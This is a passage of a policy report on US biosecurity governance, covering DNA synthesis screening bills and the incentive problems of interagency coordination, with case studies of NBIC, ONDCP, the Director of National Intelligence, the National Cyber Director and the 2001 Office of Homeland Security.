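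The requirement would apply to all suppliers selling to US customers, and the bill provides for audits and for tests by people posing as attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. It also lists a second bipartisan bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which would assign work to NIST. ChinaTalk describes a House bill by Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan as narrower than the Senate bill.

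The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Its proposed law would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whoever the buyer is. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against a range of sequences, including AI-designed ones. Even on this schedule, binding rules for private orders would probably not arrive before 2028, more than four years after the first executive order.

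S. 3741 will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless it passes first. Congress could also put the November policy into law unchanged, which would make it harder for a later president to withdraw but would still not cover private buyers. Or Congress could leave the matter to the White House and watch how the policy works.

### Objections and replies

An older article, *Double-Edged DNA* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued for voluntary guidelines because regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change. The Microsoft-led study supports part of this argument. Companies fixed their software before the study was published, while the White House took 18 months to replace a framework it had already decided to change. But voluntary screening does not cover suppliers that choose not to take part. A law could require suppliers to use screeners that pass NIST's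 current tests and let NIST decide what the tests contain. NIST could then add a new kind of AI-designed sequence to the tests without waiting for Congress.

Suppliers have had more trouble with unclear rules than with the idea of regulation. A supplier can check whether a sequence resembles a known toxin, but predicting what an unfamiliar sequence would do is much harder. Ram complained that the government had set a date for the harder task without explaining how to do it. Under the November policy, NIST will maintain the list and the algorithm, so companies won't have to decide on their own. According to the Congressional Research Service, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium still has to work out how the policy fits with its own protocol.

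Major US suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market. They already pay for screening, and such a law would make their competitors pay for it too. The November policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip safeguards. But established companies could use their influence to shape rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this kind of regulatory capture among the main challenges. It also recommends expanding the industry of outside companies that provide screening, which would make such rules easier for small suppliers to follow if the services were affordable.

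Screening burdens researchers mostly with delay and paperwork. Science|Business noted in 2023 that checks on customers could mean stricter vetting for scientists around the world. A scientist at a small institute or a new company may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than one at a famous university. Supporters of screening accept that these burdens matter. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), written for Sentinel Bio, a funder of DNA security work, includes cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among its goals for 2030.

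They also want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by then, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. To roughly estimate the protection this might give, suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen and each catches nine dangerous orders in ten. A supplier chosen at random would then catch a dangerous order 72 percent of the time. If someone sent the order to three suppliers at random, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one filled it, but a 98 percent chance that at least one flagged it. Reporting suspicious orders to someone who can investigate quickly could therefore prevent more harm than refusing them.

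That calculation assumes that the buyer does not know which suppliers screen. Monrad and colleagues want policies to preserve this uncertainty. The November policy may make that harder, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone else who learns this will also know which are not. A law covering every supplier would remove most of this problem within the United States.

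A U.S. screening rule would still leave customers able to order from countries with weaker rules. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers. Hopkins argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep selling to Americans, even without a treaty. Suppliers that do not sell to the United States would not have that incentive. ChinaTalk proposes that the American and Chinese governments discuss screening in their AI talks.

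New technology may also weaken screening. Monrad and colleagues report that scientists have found new ways to assemble genomes from very short pieces of DNA, so checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. They also warn that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless someone updates them, but they expect better algorithms and checks on shorter sequences to help. They still consider screening worth the effort, though they would give it lower priority if it became much less reliable. Benchtop machines are another weak point. The November policy requires them to refuse unauthorized jobs, but Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing them.

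## Why coordination without authority or money often fails

The White House had the authority to order its own science office to write a DNA screening policy, but the policy still came 15 months late. Much of the other work on AI-enabled biological misuse depends on departments helping each other voluntarily. They often choose not to, even when everyone involved is competent and acting in good faith.

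### Why an agency declines

Suppose the agency that tests AI models could run a laboratory trial of a new chatbot. The trial would cost the agency $10 million and benefit the country by $30 million, to use invented figures. Only $5 million of that benefit would help the agency do its own job. Another $15 million would go to HHS, which would learn which drugs to stockpile, and the remaining $10 million would go to DHS. The country would be $20 million better off, but the agency would be $5 million worse off, so it would decline to run the trial.

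The head of the agency doesn't have to be selfish to make this choice. Congress funds the agency for its own mission and will ask how well it carried out that mission. A manager who spent $10 million to get $5 million of results would have trouble explaining it at the next budget hearing.

A coordinator with convening power can call a meeting where the three agencies learn what the trial is worth to each of them. If the testing agency discovers that the trial would also save it $6 million on other tests, its own benefit rises to $11 million and it goes ahead. But if its figures were already right, it still faces the same loss after the meeting.

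The agencies could also agree to share the cost. If HHS paid $4 million and DHS paid $2 million, the testing agency would spend only $4 million for a benefit of $5 million, and all three would gain more than they spent. But HHS and DHS may each refuse to contribute in the hope that the other will pay the whole $6 million. Federal law lets one agency buy services from another, but HHS could use only money that Congress had provided for a purpose that covers the trial.

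Congress could avoid the bargaining by creating a shared budget line, which is money set aside for the joint purpose. The line doesn't have to cover the whole cost, because anything above $5 million makes the trial worthwhile for the agency. However, agencies may claim the money for work they would have done anyway. If the agency has another project that costs $10 million and is worth $12 million to its own mission, a $6 million contribution to that project gives the country nothing new.

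An official with coordination authority could order the agency to run the trial. The agency would still lose $5 million, so it would have a reason to do the work late or badly. It would also have to find the $10 million somewhere. If it canceled a project worth $12 million to the country, the country would still gain $18 million, but if the project were worth $40 million, the country would lose $10 million. The official therefore needs to know what the agency would stop doing before giving the order.

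| What the coordinator has | Agency pays | Agency's own benefit | Agency's gain or loss | Does the trial go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $5 million | −$5 million | No |
| A meeting | $10 million | $5 million | −$5 million | Only if the agency learns of a further benefit or the others agree to pay |
| A shared budget line that pays $6 million | $4 million | $5 million | +$1 million | Yes |
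| A binding instruction | $10 million | $5 million | −$5 million | Yes, but perhaps late or badly |

### Committees, data, staff and elections

Congress makes it harder for agencies to share costs. HHS, Defense, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Agriculture get most of their annual funding through six different appropriations subcommittees in each chamber. The members who fund the testing agency must find the $10 million within their own subcommittee's spending limit, while the savings appear in budgets that other members control. Annual spending laws also generally forbid agencies from jointly funding an interagency board unless Congress has specifically approved it.

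An agency may also hold data that it has no right to share, because states and companies often supply information on condition that the agency keep it confidential. The agency might then be unable to help, even if it is willing and has the money.

Coordinators without a budget usually borrow staff. The lending agency typically keeps paying the salary and loses the employee's work, while other agencies get most of the benefit, as with the laboratory trial. Borrowed employees also expect to return to their home agency, which will decide on their promotion, so they have little reason to press for something it opposes.

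Agencies may also stay out of a shared program because a new administration could abolish it. For example, an agency might have to spend $10 million to join a program that it expects to bring $6 million in benefits a year for two years. If the program lasts both years, the agency comes out $2 million ahead. If there is an even chance that a new president will abolish the program after the first year, the expected benefit falls to $9 million, and the agency does better to stay out. Agencies that stay out for this reason make the program weaker and easier to abolish.

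### The National Biosurveillance Integration Center

In 2007, Congress created the National Biosurveillance Integration Center within DHS to combine other agencies' data on human, animal and plant disease, food and the environment. Congress hoped that someone looking at all the data together would notice an outbreak or attack sooner.

Under the law, member agencies must use their "best efforts" to share information with the center. They must also connect their data systems to it and lend it staff. But an agency becomes a member only by signing an agreement, and no agency has to sign.

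GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2009) reported that seven of the center's eleven partner agencies had signed. Only one had completed an agreement to share data. The agreement covered a single source of food safety data, which the agency had not yet begun to send. Two agencies had lent staff, and one of them did not send a replacement when the first assignment ended.

Congress set up the center to combine the government's data, but the center received no raw data from its partners, such as the symptoms that emergency rooms record before anyone makes a diagnosis. Five partners sent finished reports, but these described outbreaks they had already found. More than 98 percent of the center's data came from public sources outside the federal government, including foreign news articles.

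The center published a strategic plan in 2012 to clarify its purpose and improve cooperation. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found some improvement, but not much.

| | 2009 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Partners GAO counted | 11 | 19 |
| Partners sharing raw data | 0 | 5 |
| Partners with staff at the center | 1 | 3 |
| Center's annual budget | $8 million | $10 million to $13 million |

The counts are not strictly comparable, because in 2015 GAO counted some parts of departments separately.

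Several agencies had legal reasons for withholding data. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gets much of its information from states, under agreements that limit what it can pass on. It could remove personal details, but some of the data would be too old to act on by the time it finished. The Food and Drug Administration held confidential information from companies, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had to protect patients' medical records.

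Officials at one other agency feared that sharing data too widely could harm agricultural trade or public confidence in safety. Another agency mentioned reluctance to give health data to a department that also does law enforcement, because people outside public health might see the data without understanding them.

The agencies with the most data had the least to gain from the center. Eight of the eleven with major disease surveillance duties told GAO that its work did little or nothing to help them identify outbreaks, because they already had the information or could get it faster from each other. Agencies with smaller roles were more positive about the center but had less to contribute. Only two of the 19 partners regularly joined its daily call.

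This looks like the incentive problem in the invented example, but the idea behind the center may also have been unsound. Thirteen partners thought it at least moderately important to have a federal body that combines such data, but seven doubted that the center's mission was feasible. Officials at one agency pointed out that nobody had ever detected a large biological threat by combining data in this way. GAO's options for Congress ranged from giving the center new legal authority to obtain data to repealing the law that created it. GAO cautioned that even with more data, the center might not find patterns that lead to earlier warnings.

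The center's record therefore cannot prove that more authority would have made the center succeed, but it does show that an office can expect little data when its partners are free to refuse and see little benefit in sharing.

The center later did better without new powers over other agencies. According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2023), CDC still could not share its raw data and considered it impractical to renegotiate its agreements with each state. The center looked for data that was easier to get. It partnered with Veterans Affairs in 2015, and since June 2017 approved analysts have been able to use de-identified medical data. It also gained access to flight and cargo data from Customs and Border Protection, another part of DHS.

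The center's budget, which had grown to about $16 million a year by 2023, also helped. The center paid part of the cost of its three liaisons, from Agriculture, Interior and Veterans Affairs, which made it cheaper for those departments to take part. Eleven of the twelve agencies that GAO interviewed said they used the center's reports. That probably overstates how widely the reports were used, since GAO chose agencies partly because they knew the reports or had lent staff.

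An office that tried to combine AI test results with intelligence and developers' records would face similar limits. Much of the information is classified or belongs to companies, so the office would need both the legal right to receive it and partners willing to share it.

### The 2018 biodefense strategy and its successor

The integration center was meant to combine data, but nobody had the job of using such data to decide spending. GAO found in 2017 that the government had no way to use information about biological threats to set budget priorities across agencies, according to the trade publication HSToday.

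President Trump's National Biodefense Strategy of September 2018 was meant to coordinate biodefense programs and spending across agencies. An accompanying memorandum created the eight-agency Biodefense Steering Committee, chaired by the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and a Biodefense Coordination Team. Each agency would list its biodefense programs and what it spent on them, and the team would compare the lists with the strategy's goals to look for gaps and duplication. The agencies and the White House would then agree on joint guidance, which each agency would consider when writing its budget request.

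For *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020), GAO asked officials from all eight agencies about the strategy's first year. All thought the process for finding gaps was somewhat or very well designed, but only one agency's officials thought the governing bodies were well placed to assign new responsibilities after finding a gap.

Officials from four agencies were reluctant to take money from their core missions for needs the group identified. Officials from four agencies said the committee had no authority to decide how agencies allocate their resources. The committee was supposed to reach consensus and send disagreements to the National Security Council (NSC), the President's forum for security policy. But neither the 2018 memorandum nor the one governing the NSC explained how to reach a decision on moving resources between agencies. When GAO asked HHS for details, officials referred back to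 these procedures.

The first year's work was also short of people and money. One agency had no full-time staff for the effort, so employees fitted it around their regular duties. Not every agency could lend someone full-time to the coordination team, and agencies without a separate budget line for biodefense struggled to say how much they spent on it. HHS asked Congress for $5 million to help administer the strategy in fiscal year 2020, but Congress did not provide it.

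The White House was also slow. The agencies were supposed to have milestones and an agreed division of responsibilities ready for its approval within 120 days of the strategy's release. A year after that deadline, NSC staff had still not approved them. Officials from two agencies said NSC staff turnover had caused a "lapse in momentum".

GAO was judging a new process that a government shutdown had interrupted. Some officials believed the process could transform biodefense if it had time to develop. HHS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to write down how the group would make joint decisions. But GAO published its report in February 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading.

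The first full assessment of biodefense programs and spending reached the White House only in late 2020. That was too late to inform decisions during the pandemic, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021). The commission argued that the committee was bound to struggle because one department cannot tell another what to do. The committee could not even compel agencies to attend meetings or provide information. The commission had wanted the White House to lead since 2015, so it was not a neutral judge, but agencies had told GAO much the same.

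President Biden's 2022 strategy abolished the committee and the coordination team. GAO had recommended that DHS work through the committee to define what the country needs in order to prepare for and respond to a major biological incident. GAO later closed the recommendation as no longer valid because the committee no longer existed.

Biden put the national security adviser in charge of coordination and told agencies to prioritize biodefense in their budgets. This partly solved the problem, because an adviser who works near the President can settle disputes that a health secretary cannot, as long as the President cares about the result. But the strategy did not give the adviser a biodefense budget to distribute among agencies. The arrangement also depended on having enough White House staff to follow the work of a dozen agencies.

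### White House staffing, 2024 to 2026

By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some of that work took place in the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in December 2022.

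After Trump returned to office, the White House quickly removed all the pandemic office's staff, and the NSC's health security unit closed. The work passed to a small, changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field, and an Air Force doctor.

This account relies heavily on four unnamed former officials. All four had worked for Biden, though three had also worked for Trump. The White House did not answer questions about staffing, but said its commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". It also called Biden's DNA screening policy inadequate despite the number of people who had worked on it, and it is true that a large staff does not guarantee a good policy.

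The President left the pandemic office empty even though Congress had created it by law. The law may have made the office easier to bring back, since Congress did not have to create it again. The White House revived it in spring 2026, as Ebola spread in Africa.

There is a reasonable case for moving the office's work into the NSC, as the Trump administration did. The Atlantic Council argues that a separate office had split pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefense, which the NSC already handled. Early in an outbreak, officials may not know whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate, so it makes sense for one team to cover all three. The Atlantic Council also points out that presidents have organized this work in different ways for more than a century, and that a reorganization is not in itself a sign of neglect.

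A president can also reorganize NSC staff without changing a law, and those staff rarely testify before Congress, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the merged team was doing its job. But the administration's staff cuts at the same time were a larger problem. The Atlantic Council, which defends the merger, acknowledges that the cuts left too few officials to address biological events. Combining the two teams could have improved coordination, but only if enough people from both had stayed.

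Funding fell much less than staffing. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year back in office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The administration has proposed further cuts. Most programs therefore still had money, but the White House had few people to coordinate them. Reorganizations also broke up parts of ODNI and DHS that had dealt with biological threats.

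This was the latest turn in a cycle. Participants in a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said White House interest had repeatedly risen and fallen over nearly 30 years and six administrations (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, *Biosecurity 2026*, 2026). Presidents of both parties made the changes since 2009.

| Administration | Created or restored | Removed |
|---|---|---|
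| Obama | A temporary Ebola coordinator, then an NSC directorate for health security and biodefense | The special assistant for health and biodefense, after the 2009 flu pandemic |
| Trump, first term | The HHS-led steering committee, then a COVID-19 coordinator | The NSC directorate |
| Biden | The NSC directorate and the new pandemic office | The steering committee |
| Trump, second term | The pandemic office, revived in 2026 | The pandemic office's original staff and the NSC's health security unit |

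The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense attributes the pattern to presidents who assume, or hope, that the latest biological crisis will be the only one of their term. An agency that has seen several coordinators come and go has good reason to wait before committing staff or money to the next one.

### The new AI initiatives

By August 2026 the White House was paying more attention to biology again. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI had recently held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. It also mentioned a Politico report about a new initiative involving the White House's cybersecurity office and a top HHS official.

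The initiative may cover biology, but that is unconfirmed. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites it as a sign of growing interest in the dangers of AI but does not describe its scope. An HHS official could be there to work on pathogens, but HHS also helps protect hospitals from hackers, so the same two offices would be natural partners on a project unrelated to biological weapons.

It is also unclear whether the AI task force that the administration formed in autumn 2026 covers biology. A general responsibility for AI could include it, but officials may concentrate on hacking, as they did in the June executive order. The task force's membership, especially whether it includes HHS, will matter as much as its official scope. Unless the task force can direct agencies or help pay for their work, it can do little for the testing agency in the invented example beyond holding more meetings.

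### Two coordinators who managed without formal power

Some coordinators have succeeded without direct control over other agencies. In October 2014, a man died of Ebola in Dallas and two nurses who had treated him caught the disease. President Obama appointed Ron Klain, a former chief of staff to two vice presidents, to coordinate the response. Klain could not command the departments and had no large budget of his own. By the time he left in February 2015, Ebola had not spread any further within the United States.

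The Year 2000 problem threatened computers because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might treat 2000 as 1900. In February 1998, President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the repairs and chose John Koskinen, a former senior official at the White House budget office, to chair it. Koskinen had a small staff and no control over agency budgets, but the government's essential systems kept working when the date changed.

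Both men had visible support from their presidents. A secretary who refused to help Klain could expect to hear from Obama. Clinton ordered agency heads to give the Year 2000 problem the highest priority and to provide Koskinen with the information and staff he asked for. The order made it much harder for a secretary to justify refusing Koskinen, though it did not let him overrule one.

Both also had funding, even if they did not control it. Congress provided about $5.4 billion in emergency funding for Ebola in December 2014 and about $3.35 billion for computer repairs in 1998. These are therefore examples of coordination without formal authority, but not without money.

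Publicity put further pressure on agencies in the Year 2000 case. The budget office published quarterly reports on their progress, and the chairman of a House subcommittee gave the agencies letter grades. In the invented example, if the agency's leaders would give up $6 million to avoid a public failing grade, they would be better off running the trial than refusing.

The Year 2000 problem was also easier because each agency's repairs mostly protected that agency. An agency that ignored the problem might be unable to pay benefits or its own employees. Similarly, the testing agency would have paid for the trial without a coordinator if $25 million of the $30 million benefit had fallen within its mission. Everyone also knew the Year 2000 deadline, and nobody could postpone it.

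It is hard to say how much credit the coordinators deserve. Ebola spreads through direct contact with body fluids, so well-equipped hospitals could probably have contained it anyway. Countries that spent far less on the Year 2000 problem also had few serious failures.

Coordination can fail even with presidential attention and emergency money. In 2020 the White House had a Coronavirus Task Force, and Congress provided far more money than it had for Ebola. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense still judged that the federal response was often disorganized and contradictory, with states competing for protective equipment.

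AI-enabled biological misuse has few of the features that helped Klain and Koskinen. It has no known date, and an agency that ignores it may see nothing go wrong for years. Most of the benefit of an agency's work on it goes to others. The White House could still copy the Year 2000 reports by publishing which agencies have responded to each test finding, though it would have to leave out classified findings.

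The President's attention would be harder to reproduce, because Klain's post lasted about four months and Koskinen's council about two years, while developers will keep releasing models that someone has to test. For drug policy, intelligence and cybersecurity, Congress has created permanent coordinating posts and written some of their powers into law.

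## What formal powers over other agencies achieve

The drug policy director can block other agencies from moving some money, while the cyber director's powers are mostly advisory. Comparing such posts helps show which powers change what departments do.

### From a meeting to an order

A coordinator's powers can range from calling a meeting to giving an order. Most of them work through the yearly budget, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) assembles for the President.

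| Power, from weak to strong | What the coordinator can do | When it applies | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | Call agencies together and ask for help | Any time | Any agency that declines |
| Access to data | Obtain agencies' records and spending figures | Before planning starts and after agencies spend the money | An agency that must keep the data confidential |
| Review of plans | Judge whether an agency's plans fit a shared strategy | Mostly in spring, as agencies plan | A department head who goes ahead anyway |
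| Advice on budgets | Recommend what an agency should request | Spring to early autumn | The department head, then OMB |
| Budget certification | Rule formally on whether a request is adequate | Summer and autumn | OMB, the President or Congress, by providing less |
| Moving money | Shift funds, or stop an agency from shifting them | After Congress appropriates the money | Congress, and often OMB or the agency losing the money |
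| Binding instructions | Tell an agency what to do | Any time | The President, or Congress by law or by refusing money |

The order is approximate. An adviser who clearly speaks for the President may get more from a meeting than a little-known official gets from a formal ruling. A power to move money is also weak if the agency losing the money has to agree.

### Where each power enters the budget year

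The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, but agencies start planning for it about 18 months earlier. GAO's *ONDCP Efforts to Manage the National Drug Control Budget* (1999) sets out the calendar the drug policy office followed for fiscal year 1999.

1. In April 1997, the office sent departments its budget guidance. It added specific priorities in June.
2. Over the summer, agencies sent requests to their departments. The office reviewed copies and told department heads what to change.
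3. In September and October, most departments sent their requests to OMB and to the office for review. The office issued most of its certification decisions in November and the last two in December.
4. On 25 November, OMB gave departments its preliminary decisions, known as the "passback". Departments could appeal to OMB and then to the President.
5. In February 1998, the President sent his budget to Congress, which could change any figure in it.

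A coordinator who wants to influence a department's budget request must act before the department commits to it. OMB can later reverse any gain the coordinator makes, and Congress can reverse OMB's decision.

Agencies can move money only after Congress has appropriated it. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* explains that a transfer moves money from one account to another, which an agency may do only if a law allows it. Reprogramming changes how an agency uses money within the same account, which agencies generally have more freedom to do. Either may still need approval from the department head and sometimes OMB.

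This calendar is slow for a threat that changes with each new AI model. A test result that reached officials in October 2026 could influence guidance in spring 2027 and departments' budget requests that autumn. Congress would debate those requests in 2028, and any new money would arrive in October 2028 at the earliest. Certification could help pay for laboratories and permanent staff, but an urgent response would need existing funds or an emergency appropriation.

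### The Office of National Drug Control Policy

Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) within the Executive Office of the President in 1988. ONDCP, whose director is often called the drug czar, coordinates 19 agencies and oversees a $44 billion budget, according to its *2026 National Drug Control Strategy Released* (2026). For its own work in fiscal year 2026, ONDCP (2025) requested 72 staff and $21.8 million, or about $1 for every $2,000 it oversees.

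The U.S. Code section *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors* requires each agency to send its drug budget request to the Office of National Drug Control Policy at the same time as it sends the request to its own superiors. If the office's director finds the request inadequate, the agency must include the director's funding levels in its submission to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and state how the change would affect its other work. The director then tells Congress whether the submission contains enough money. This procedure controls what an agency requests, but OMB and the President can still choose a lower figure.

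The director has further powers once Congress has provided the money:

- An agency needs the director's approval before asking Congress to move more than $5 million, or 10 percent of a program or account, within the drug budget. If the director does not answer within 30 days, the request counts as approved. The agency head can appeal a refusal to the President.
- The director can transfer up to 3 percent of an agency's drug money to another agency, but only if both agency heads agree.
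- The director can issue a "fund control notice", which tells an agency when to spend drug money and on which activities. The notice cannot contradict a specific appropriation or a statute.

The law also requires agencies to lend employees who work on drug control when the director asks, up to 50 a year from the Defense Department and 10 from any other agency. The director writes the performance evaluations of those who work at ONDCP and can pay them bonuses, so they depend less on their home agency's approval.

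ONDCP has a similarly firm right to data. Agencies must give it information about their drug programs on request and account for their drug spending by 1 February each year. Its *National Drug Control Budget 2026 Compliance Review Report* presents these accounts to Congress, so ONDCP regularly uses this power.

#### The 1997 dispute with the Pentagon

The best-known test of certification came in November 1997, when the director, retired general Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Pentagon's drug budget. It was the first such refusal, according to *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997), a report in Government Executive, a magazine for federal managers.

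The Pentagon planned to spend $809 million on drug control in fiscal year 1999, $39 million less than Congress had provided the year before. McCaffrey wanted another $141 million. An unnamed ONDCP official told the Los Angeles Times, "We're doing this to make a point." Defense Secretary William Cohen called the request excessive and said some of the work in the Andes would need new authority from Congress.

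McCaffrey also gave his letter to *The Washington Post*. The White House spokesman responded that OMB would help the two sides settle the matter quietly rather than in the newspaper. In December, after McCaffrey had appealed to OMB and the President, the Pentagon agreed to a budget of $883 million. A budget document held by the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs shows where the money went.

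| Activity | McCaffrey's request | Final increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing coca production in the Andes | $75 million | $60.8 million |
| Training Mexican forces | $24 million | $4.0 million |
| Operations in the Caribbean | $12 million | $8.5 million |
| National Guard | $30 million | $15 million, from expected savings |
| Air reconnaissance | None | $2.1 million |

McCaffrey got a little over half of the new money he wanted, and the Pentagon's planned cut became an increase. But the refusal may not fully explain the change, because the $809 million was a preliminary figure and a Pentagon official had told ONDCP in September that the department might add more.

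The refusal's legal basis was also weaker than it looked. The law then in use required departments to comply with ONDCP's recommendations before going to OMB, but the Pentagon had not. GAO notes that the provisions creating ONDCP had expired on 30 September 1997, five weeks before the refusal. Congress kept funding the office but did not renew its authority until October 1998. McCaffrey seems to have won mainly by taking the dispute to OMB and the President.

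#### What certification changed elsewhere

GAO examined four agencies in detail. Only the Pentagon ended up with more in the President's budget than in its own first request.

| Agency | First request | President's budget | ONDCP's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | About $1.4 billion | $1.25 billion | Certified |
| Customs Service | $844 million | $673 million | Certified |
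| Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration | $1.65 billion | $1.36 billion | Certified after HHS added $192 million |
| Defense Department | $809 million | $883 million | Refused |

OMB can take back part of a coordinator's gain, as it did with the budget of the agency for substance abuse and mental health. ONDCP drafted a letter refusing to certify the agency's budget and demanding at least $450 million more, mostly for drug treatment. After two meetings, HHS added $192 million, and ONDCP certified the request. OMB accepted the extra treatment money but cut other spending on substance abuse by $75.6 million. The threat had moved money toward ONDCP's priority, but the total rose by much less than the treatment money.

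ONDCP also asked OMB for $719 million for several agencies. The President approved an extra $100 million, which OMB would divide on ONDCP's advice. This gave ONDCP something like a small shared budget line. ONDCP recommended $25 million for border inspection equipment.

Congress had a larger effect than any of this. It provided $816 million more for drug control than the President had requested, about 11 times the increase in the Pentagon's request. Most or all of the extra money came from emergency appropriations.

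#### Effects on the drug problem

These powers are useful only if ONDCP has a strategy to judge the budgets against. GAO's *Drug Misuse* found that ONDCP did not have the legally required strategy in 2017 or 2018, and that its 2019 strategy did not fully comply with the law.

Overdose deaths later exceeded 100,000 a year, then fell to about 80,000 in 2024, according to provisional data that GAO cites. Neither figure shows whether ONDCP's powers work, because fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, made the drug supply much deadlier, and nobody knows how many people would have died if the departments had set their drug budgets on their own.

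ONDCP also distributes hundreds of millions of dollars in grants to communities. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, ONDCP (2026) proposed moving its grant programs to the Justice Department and HHS. After the move, it would keep its formal powers over other agencies' budgets but have much less money to distribute.

### The Director of National Intelligence

The Director of National Intelligence has the strongest budget powers of the four coordinators. The 9/11 Commission wanted the director to receive all the money for national intelligence and distribute it to the agencies (Congressional Research Service, 2004). In December 2004, Congress created the post but left most of the agencies and their money inside departments.

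The Director of National Intelligence tells agencies what to prioritize and then decides on a single National Intelligence Program budget to present to the President. Unlike the drug czar, who rules on budget requests that others have written, the director writes the budget. Under the U.S. Code, OMB must release the appropriated money "at the exclusive direction" of the director. The money still passes through the departments, but if a department's finance officer disobeys, the director must report it to the President and Congress within 15 days.

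Moving money during the year is harder. The director needs OMB's approval and must consult the department head. Transfers out of a department in any one year must total less than $150 million and less than 5 percent of its national intelligence money, unless its head agrees to more. The $150 million limit is the stricter one for any department with over $3 billion in the program, so a department with $10 billion could lose at most about 1.5 percent without its head's consent.

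The Pentagon also keeps considerable control. Military intelligence has a separate budget process, and the director only takes part in preparing that budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Programs, Management, and Enduring Issues*. The Secretary of Defense must also ensure that the budgets of the department's intelligence agencies meet the military's needs. The 2004 law told the President to write guidelines that respected department heads' existing responsibilities, which gave a secretary grounds to object to the director's decisions.

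The director can also decide what intelligence agencies should collect and settle conflicts between them, unless the President directs otherwise. In 2009 the director, Dennis Blair, tried to use his authority to choose his own representatives abroad, a role CIA stations had traditionally filled. Leon Panetta, the head of the CIA, was junior to Blair on paper but told his staff to ignore the instruction. The dispute went to the President, and the White House sided with Panetta.

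Outsiders know much less about how directors have used their budget powers, because most of the intelligence budget is classified. Agencies may also comply without a public dispute, so the known disputes could make directors' powers look weaker than they are.

The effect on intelligence is even harder to judge, because plots that agencies stopped may never become public. Congress also greatly increased intelligence spending after 2001, which could explain any improvement. In one serious failure, a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on 25 December 2009, when several agencies already held pieces of information about him. The National Counterterrorism Center, which the director oversees, existed to combine such information, but the Senate intelligence committee later found that no agency had considered itself responsible for tracking all terrorist threats.

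### The National Cyber Director

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in January 2021 to advise the President and coordinate national cybersecurity policy. Under the U.S. Code section *National Cyber Director*, the director reviews agencies' annual budget proposals and advises their heads on whether the proposals fit the national strategy, but the agencies do not have to change anything in response. The office can use another agency's staff only with that agency's consent.

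The law also states that it does not change the authority of any department head. *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, an article on the national security law website Lawfare, concludes that the director has no independent authority except to hire staff.

The office has gained some influence by working with OMB. Each summer from 2022 to 2024, the two offices jointly sent agencies a list of cybersecurity priorities for their next budget requests. Ignoring the cyber director's advice was riskier for an agency when the advice also came from OMB, which would soon decide how much money to include for that agency in the President's budget. This arrangement needed no new law, but it would end if OMB lost interest.

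GAO reported in February 2024 that the office's strategy and implementation plan lacked outcome measures and cost estimates. Without outcome measures, the office could count the tasks agencies finished but could not show that federal networks were safer. The number of successful attacks would not show this either, because it also depends on what hackers attempt and what agencies detect.

The post then had no confirmed holder from 20 January 2025, when Harry Coker left, until Sean Cairncross started on 2 August. Departments prepare their requests during those months, so a vacancy then does more damage than one of the same length in winter. Politico's report may imply that the office joined an HHS official in a 2026 initiative on biological risks. If so, the office would have no power under its own statute to direct HHS.

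### The 2001 Office of Homeland Security

President Bush created the Office of Homeland Security by executive order on 8 October 2001 and chose Tom Ridge to lead it. Ridge reviewed agencies' homeland security budgets and certified to OMB how much money he thought they needed. OMB did not have to accept his figures, and the order left departments' existing authority unchanged.

The President's next budget proposed $37.7 billion for homeland security, nearly twice the previous year's level. Ridge's office helped prepare it, but after the attacks the President, Congress and most departments wanted to spend more. The increase is therefore weak evidence of what Ridge could have achieved against opposition.

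When Ridge supported combining the agencies that guard the border, officials in the several departments that ran them resisted losing them. He could propose a merger to the President, but he could not carry one out himself.

Members of Congress from both parties had a different complaint. Ridge, a presidential adviser whom the Senate had never confirmed, declined to testify formally before the committee that would approve much of the new spending. Bush had at first opposed a new department, but he proposed one in June 2002 and signed the law creating it that November.

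The new Department of Homeland Security brought together all or part of 22 agencies, including the Coast Guard and those responsible for customs and border patrol. Its secretary could give them orders, request money for them and answer to Congress for the results, which Ridge had been unable to do.

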